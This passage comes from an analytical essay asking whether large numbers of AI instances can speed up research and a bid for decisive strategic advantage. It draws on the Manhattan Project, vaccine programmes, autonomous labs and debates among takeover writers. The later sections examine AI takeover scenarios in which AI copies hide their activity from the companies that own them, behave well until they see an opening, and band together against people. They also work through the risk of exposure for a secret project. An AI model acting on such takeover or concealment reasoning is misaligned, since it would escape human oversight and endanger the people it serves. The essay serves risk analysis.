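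That November they cancelled the centrifuge and decided to build the other three at full scale without pilot plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The cost eventually passed $2 billion. A history published by Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, says the project's leaders kept the electromagnetic method only reluctantly. Yet the plant did the final stage of enrichment for the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. Trying several methods made sense because more planning probably couldn't have removed the uncertainty.

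The first test still didn't come until July 1945, two and a half years after President Roosevelt approved the plants. The builders had to finish enormous factories, which then had to run for months to produce enough material. In 1944, measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor unexpectedly showed that it would go off too early in the simple bomb planned for it, so the scientists had to switch to a much harder design. They couldn't have made those measurements before a reactor had produced some plutonium.

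The US Covid vaccine programme overlapped even more steps. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO's follow-up report, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), describes how the programme backed vaccines that worked in different ways. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown the doses away. CIDRAP's *GAO highlights COVID vaccine supply chain, drug transparency issues* reports that the programme had directed more than $10 billion to manufacturers by November 2020.

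Very little of the remaining time went on design. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public, and US regulators authorized it that December. In Pfizer's trial, volunteers got two doses three weeks apart, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. The final analysis counted 170 infections among some 43,000 people. With twice as many volunteers, the infections would have come about twice as fast, but this wouldn't have shortened the three weeks between doses or the two months of safety data that regulators wanted after the second dose.

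Amodei says approval took nine months and arguably should have taken about two. Approval in two months would probably have meant accepting less safety data or deliberately infecting volunteers. Extra planners can't make those choices about procedure and risk on a society's behalf.

### A forecast and its first evidence

Amodei's essay lists five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve:

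- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Cleverness can't choose between theories when nobody has the measurements.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict some systems far ahead, however much computing power they have.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
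- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years' worth in that time, but very skeptical of 100 years' worth in one year, because biologists must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times. His figures are at least consistent, because if a new drug takes a year from start to finish and biologists need three to five tries, they would need three to five years, and they can work on many diseases at once.

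The forecast depends on most major discoveries being independent of one another. Amodei's main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. More or better researchers might have shortened that delay, because what was missing was an idea. But one well-chosen example doesn't show that most discoveries are like this, and we don't know whether a million similar instances would have had the idea.

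Automated laboratories offer some early evidence about how long a round of experiments takes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the system tested nearly 30,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698.

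Each mixture normally took 20 hours to incubate, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations of 30 hours take less than eight days. Even if the mixtures in a round couldn't all incubate at once, incubation accounts for only part of the six months. Between rounds, people diluted ingredients so the robots could measure them accurately, bought chemicals that GPT-5 had specified, and improved the DNA and the cell extract that went into every mixture. The last three rounds together took only two months.

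More planners would hardly have helped, since GPT-5 suggested so many extra ingredients that the researchers asked it to rank them. It's also unclear how much the model's reasoning contributed. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the previous record, but the experiments also began using improved DNA and cell extract in that round.

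Other laboratories have shortened rounds much further. Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes and tests new materials, completes rounds about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the robots may have to stop until a graduate student wakes up and logs in. Checking results also takes time. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported making dozens of new materials in days, but had to correct the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new.

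*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that made a similar mistake and recovered from it. In a protein-screening experiment, the system wrongly identified a molecule as an improvement. Control tests showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. People still review its designs and supervise the robots.

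These systems make cell-free protein, powders and similar things that robots handle well. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes another system, which runs its own experiments on yeast. None of them tests drugs on animals or people, which is where Amodei expects some of the longest waits, so they can't confirm his forecast. But they suggest that in simple experiments, equipment and the need for human help currently cause more delay than biology does.

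Many scientists already come up with ideas faster than they can test them. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may have included too many heavy users of AI.

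### Can simulation replace some of the rounds?

One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to choose experiments better, to learn more from the first round, and perhaps to develop simulations or cell experiments that predict what a drug will do in people.

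Suppose a simulation can narrow the chemist's ten possible changes at each step to the two most promising. The chemist then needs to make only 256 molecules, instead of 100 million, to cover every combination of eight changes, and can test them all in one month instead of eight. A large team of instances would help here, because many simulations can run at the same time.

But the simulation has to be very accurate. If its top two choices at each step include the best change 90% of the time, the 256 molecules have only a 43% chance of including the one the chemist would have reached step by step. At 99%, the chance is 92%.

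Researchers usually need a lot of experimental data to make a simulation that accurate. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, replaced many slow laboratory measurements, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over roughly fifty years. No comparable data exists for how a new drug behaves in a living body, and Hall reports that the data to train models of large or complex experiments is hard to get. Such data also builds up slowly because, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In an unfamiliar field, researchers may therefore need the first few rounds of experiments just to build the simulation that could replace later ones.

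Some systems are hard to simulate accurately even with good data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty days. In particle physics, Amodei notes, researchers already have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. He suspects that even superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

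## Does gaining a decisive strategic advantage depend on volume of labour or on serial insight?

A country that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would need experiments, factories, allies, intelligence on its rivals, and a plan to coordinate all of these. Extra AI instances help with some of this work far more than with the rest.

### Eight kinds of strategic work

The table sorts the main tasks by Thompson's kinds of interdependence, plus team interdependence, which later researchers added. The entries are rough because one negotiation or research project can differ greatly from another.

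| Task | Interdependence | Rounds | Outside delay | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching software for flaws | Pooled | Few per program | Little | Easy |
| Analysing intelligence | Pooled reading, reciprocal interpretation | Few | Waiting for new information | Hard, sometimes for years |
| Persuading many people | Mostly pooled | Several per person | People's attention, election dates | Slow, through polls and behaviour |
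| Technical research | Mostly sequential | Several to dozens | Days to years per test | Fairly easy once a test ends |
| Production | Sequential | Few | Months to years | Easy |
| Forming the overall plan | Reciprocal | Several drafts | Little, until someone acts on it | Very hard in advance |
| Negotiating | Reciprocal | One per offer | Hours to months per reply | Easy for a signature, hard for compliance |
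| Acting in a fast-moving crisis | Team | Many | Minutes to days | Only afterwards |

Searching for software flaws is the easiest work to divide among many instances. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automatic systems found 54 planted flaws in about 54 million lines of code and repaired 43 of them. Defenders can divide this work as easily as attackers can, so an attacker with many instances gains a lasting advantage only over a defender who has fewer instances or makes repairs slowly.

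Intelligence work divides well until someone has to interpret the evidence. In 2002, US agencies with thousands of analysts wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A Senate committee later blamed a shared presumption that the weapons existed, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. A million copies of one model could likewise all misread evidence in the same way.

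Persuasion looks more promising. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Three exchanges lowered their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A developer could run a million such conversations at once. But the people might discuss the conversations with each other, and a campaign to change a vote can't achieve its aim until the vote is held.

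Negotiations and crises move only as fast as the other side responds. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators needed 13 days and some 23 drafts to get Egypt and Israel to agree. They couldn't write a new draft until both sides had objected to the previous one. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. More advisers in Washington would not have made it arrive sooner. The two governments set up a direct line the following year.

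### A campaign in six stages

Suppose a country wants a shield that would make its rivals' missiles useless. The numbers in this example are invented. The second column counts the work that any number of instances can share, measured in instance-days (the work one instance does in a day). The third counts days of thinking that instances must do in order, and the fourth counts days of waiting for tests, builders and foreign governments.

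| Stage | Shareable work | Ordered thinking | Waiting | Days with 1,000 instances | Days with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Study rivals' forces and the technology | 400,000 | 1 | 0 | 401 | 1.4 |
| 2. Choose a plan | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Develop an interceptor in ten rounds of flight tests | 300,000 | 10 | 300 | 610 | 310 |
| 4. Build a factory and make the interceptors | 100,000 | 10 | 700 | 810 | 710 |
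| 5. Agree on sites with allies in six rounds of offers | 100 | 6 | 120 | 126 | 126 |
| 6. Install and connect everything | 50,000 | 4 | 150 | 204 | 154 |

The talks with allies can go on during the third and fourth stages, so they never hold anything up. The other stages follow one another. With N instances and no coordination cost, the campaign takes

1,185 + 850,000 / N days

A thousand instances need 2,035 days and a million need 1,186. The larger team finishes 2.3 years sooner, which could easily decide a contest between states. But nearly all of that gain comes from the first hundred thousand instances, which would finish in 1,194 days, about a week after the million.

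Faster thinking adds little here either. Instances that thought fifty times as fast would cut the 35 days of sequential thinking to less than one, but the country would still have 1,150 days of waiting. The country could save up to 310 days by starting the factory as soon as it had a plan, without waiting for the tests, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would risk building the wrong factory. If the factory did have to wait for the tests, choosing them well enough to need six rounds instead of ten would save 124 days.

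The biggest saving would come from thinking of an interceptor that existing factories could make, which might shorten the fourth stage by 500 days. The formula can't show how many instances it would take to have that idea. People who write about AI takeover disagree mostly about ideas of this kind.

### Enough copies of an ordinary mind

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI copies could be dangerous through their numbers, even if none could think of something a person couldn't. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about those people even if none was a genius. The several hundred million copies he starts with would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and some could work on ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

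People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky thinks this would make things harder for the copies, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe to run, either with help from human allies or by hiding their activity from the company that owned the machines. He also expects warning signs, but he points out that people in revolutions quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

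The copies would have to do some of their work in order, because they need a safe base before they can build up equipment there, and equipment takes time to make. His main scenario avoids much of this delay because people do the slow part, as if the factory in the shield campaign had already been built. Companies and armies spread AI through the economy, perhaps including robots and weapons, because it is useful to them, and the copies mostly behave well until they see an opening.

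That strengthens the argument, but it also changes why the number of copies matters. The copies win partly because they are already in the right places when the time comes, which requires years of ordinary investment by people who trusted them.

### A better mind

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the danger to how well and how fast a machine could think. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their "best wild guess" that a superintelligence could learn to design living things to order in less than a week. They describe trees as self-copying factories that turn air into wood, and reason that anything that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories of its own.

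An AI that could do this would hardly need the fourth stage of the shield campaign. Its advantage would come from knowing how to do without factories, so Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that factories are slow without thinking that this protects anyone.

Even so, the book's story involves a lot of parallel work. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which a fictional AI called Sable runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 graphics processors. It thinks in vectors, or lists of numbers, and produces more than a trillion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares count each vector as one English word and calculate that this equals 14,000 years of human thought.

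That figure is the total work of all the processors. Each one handles 100 vectors a second, so a line of thought that stays on one processor gets through 5.8 million in sixteen hours, which the same conversion puts at thirty days of human thought. Thinking thirty times as fast as a person is a large advantage, but it is far less than 14,000 years of thought by one mind. To benefit from the larger number, Sable has to combine 200,000 lines of thought well. In the story it can. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists better performance on more parallel machines as one of the three things that set Sable apart from earlier AIs.

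Understanding AI objects that the book's first chapters argue against the one-week guess. They say AI models are so complex that people can't reliably design them to do as they are told. Living cells are complex too, so an AI might find them just as hard to design. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would understand cells far better than people understand AI models.

This depends on how many experiments the AI would need, so neither side can settle it by argument. Ginkgo's laboratory could run eight of its 20-hour incubations in a week, one after another. Eight might be plenty if the AI could work out the rest from published data. Fifty would take at least six weeks, even though this is one of the quicker experiments in biology.

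### How far ahead can anyone plan?

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that machines may far surpass today's people in many fields, but doubt that this would help much with long-range strategy. Engineers can tell a good bridge design from a bad one by testing it before anyone builds it, but nobody can confidently judge a ten-year plan for a company or a country until someone has carried it out.

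Barak and Edelman's main reason is that chance events accumulate. Weather forecasters with large computer models do much better than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as they look further ahead, until their forecasts are no better than the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman expect strategy to follow the same pattern, with AI most useful over medium time horizons.

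They also object to comparing a powerful AI with people who have no AI. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. The all-AI firm's only advantage is in setting long-term strategy, where they think extra intelligence helps least. In the shield campaign, both firms would do the research equally fast and differ only in how well they chose the plan.

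As evidence, they cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If quick reasoning were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. I would not put much weight on this, and neither should the reader: 

companies choose leaders for many qualities besides quick reasoning, and differences among people tell us little about a mind far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman reply to the first point that firms pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped.

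A reader of the essay objected to the distinction because scientists also follow plans whose value nobody can judge for years. Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew the outline would work. Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof about twenty years later.

Part of the essay is also out of date. Barak and Edelman argued that trial-and-error training gets exponentially harder as tasks get longer, because an agent that keeps failing rarely has a success to learn from. Developers have since produced agents that work for hours or days, but mostly in fields where results can be checked automatically, which isn't possible for a ten-year plan.

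### A slow world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, compare AI to electricity. They expect AI's effects to be profound but gradual, because it changes the world only when people use it, and organisations are slow to restructure around a new technology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

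They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say an enormous amount of calculation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. If they are right, a million instances would read the intelligence reports faster than a good human team but would not predict a rival's next move much better. Barak and Edelman have similar doubts about persuasion, and point out that people, though much smarter than dogs, struggle to persuade one to give up a bone.

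*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that events have already contradicted both predictions or soon will. Costello's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because giving up a false belief is usually in a person's interest.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the broadest reply. It argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals, for example, were slow to buy approved AI tools, but 76% of doctors in one study said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most for strategic advantage are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department had already signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

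This answers the point about adoption well, but it is weaker on flight tests and factories, which take time even for an army that adopts every new tool immediately. AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to get around some of these delays, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape, and it doubts that learning has to be slow. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months.

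In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the statement, so if mathematics counts as new science, both camps were too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor say that fast progress in the laboratory doesn't count against their view, which is about what happens afterwards. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

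### A few hundred soldiers

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people overestimate how much power a takeover requires. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three examples from the early 1500s.

| Leader | Own soldiers | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 at first | Aztec empire, several million people | 1519 to 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 | Inca empire, which was larger still | from 1532, complete by 1572 |
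| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 | Main ports of the Indian Ocean | 1506 to 1513 |

He thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. The invaders also had experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, who had also taken an emperor hostage. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such people before and often misjudged them.

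In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a takeover as a diplomatic process. A small group wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next. Each step depends on the last, so the work is serial, but the labour comes from other people. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

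Historians object to describing this as a victory by a few hundred men. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Groups such as the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and found the Spaniards useful. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

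Kokotajlo's account already includes the alliances, so the disagreement is mainly about who was using whom. The Spaniards ended up ruling their allies, which supports him. But if the historians are right, Cortés succeeded because he arrived when a large army was looking for a partner, and a group with the same skills might have failed twenty years earlier.

Another objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were in the middle of a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Albuquerque had no such help from disease, although he had better ships, got more support from home and wanted only the ports.

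Three successes are also too few to estimate the odds. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Opponents also learned. Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, and a later Inca rebellion destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

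For AI, the cases suggest that experience can matter more than numbers. A developer can instantly copy one instance's experience to others, but that instance has to gain it first. Instances could practise on simulated governments, though they might learn only how the simulation behaves. Kokotajlo thinks that greater intelligence might substitute for experience. The conquistadors aren't evidence for this, because they were no more intelligent than the people they fought.

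### Rivals with copies of their own

The shield campaign shows how quickly an advantage in numbers shrinks when a rival also has copies. The table assumes that the rival starts the same campaign on the same day as the country with a million instances.

| Rival's instances | Rival finishes later by |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 849 days |
| 10,000 | 84 days |
| 100,000 | 8 days |
| 500,000 | 20 hours |

A rival that starts small may grow. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in 2026, a rival with a thousand instances would have about a hundred thousand after three years. It would finish roughly 300 days late instead of 849. That delay could still be decisive, but the leader would have to use its shield before the rival had one too.

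In Karnofsky's scenario, by contrast, AIs belonging to many owners work together against people, so rivalry between the owners makes no difference. Barak and Edelman picture people defended by AIs that have only short-term goals and no reason to change sides. The two essays therefore disagree mainly about whose side most of the copies would be on, and less about what large numbers of copies can achieve. An attacker with a million instances may face several million if the defenders' copies are reliable, but if those copies are unreliable, having more of them leaves the defenders worse off.

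The defenders can also do some work that the attacker can't undo. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people prove mathematically that important software is secure. An attacker gains nothing by searching a program a million times if it has none of the flaws they are looking for.

### Searching for one winning idea

Another reader of Barak and Edelman pointed out that an AI only needs to find one plan that works, which doesn't require being better at strategy in general. A million instances could write a million plans, and only the best would matter.

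Somebody then has to recognise the best one. Suppose the true value of plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, while forecasts of that value have errors with a standard deviation of three points. If planners choose the plan with the highest forecast, its true value will on average be

- 1.0 point above the typical plan if they choose from a thousand plans
- 1.5 points above if they choose from a million
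- 1.8 points above if they choose from a thousand but make errors half as large.

The plan that looks best out of a million is usually a good but unexceptional one whose forecast happened to be far too optimistic. Better judgement therefore helps more than generating a thousand times as many plans.

This result depends on the value of plans following a bell curve. If one plan in a million were worth a hundred points, it would stand out despite errors of this size, and a wide search would be by far the best way to find it. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe that such plans exist, while Barak and Edelman doubt that anyone could identify one far in advance.

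Technical ideas are usually easier to test than political ones, so a large team of AI copies is more likely to find a decisive invention than a decisive strategy. But the copies share blind spots, so they may all miss the invention.

A country with a million instances could instead carry out several plans at once. Ten teams of a hundred thousand would each finish only a week later than one team of a million. If each plan had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. But the country would need ten factories and ten test ranges, and rivals would be more likely to notice at least one of the projects.

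### Acting in secret

Secrecy limits how many instances can act, but hardly limits how many can think at the same time, except that their electricity and chip use could be noticed. Suppose each outside action, such as buying equipment or approaching an official, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the whole project. The project would have a 90% chance of staying secret after a hundred actions, 37% after a thousand, and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand. For a 90% chance after a million actions, the risk of each would have to be about one in ten million.

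Exposure doesn't always end a project. Karnofsky thinks people could notice something wrong and still not know the full scale of the threat, and that they might hesitate to attack a group that had become strong enough to hurt them.

Keeping a secret also makes work harder to divide. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. At the Oak Ridge uranium plants, workers stored uranium solutions in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction, because nobody had told them of the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman had to travel from Los Alamos to explain it. Instances that can't share what they know would make similar mistakes. Despite its precautions, the project also failed to keep the bomb's design from Soviet spies.

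Research inside an AI company is easier to hide than a factory, and the two camps behind the joint statement agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They want companies to publish what their newest systems can do. The shield would be harder to hide. With a million instances, the first flight test could come within six weeks, but rivals watching by satellite would then have more than three years to respond before the shield was ready.
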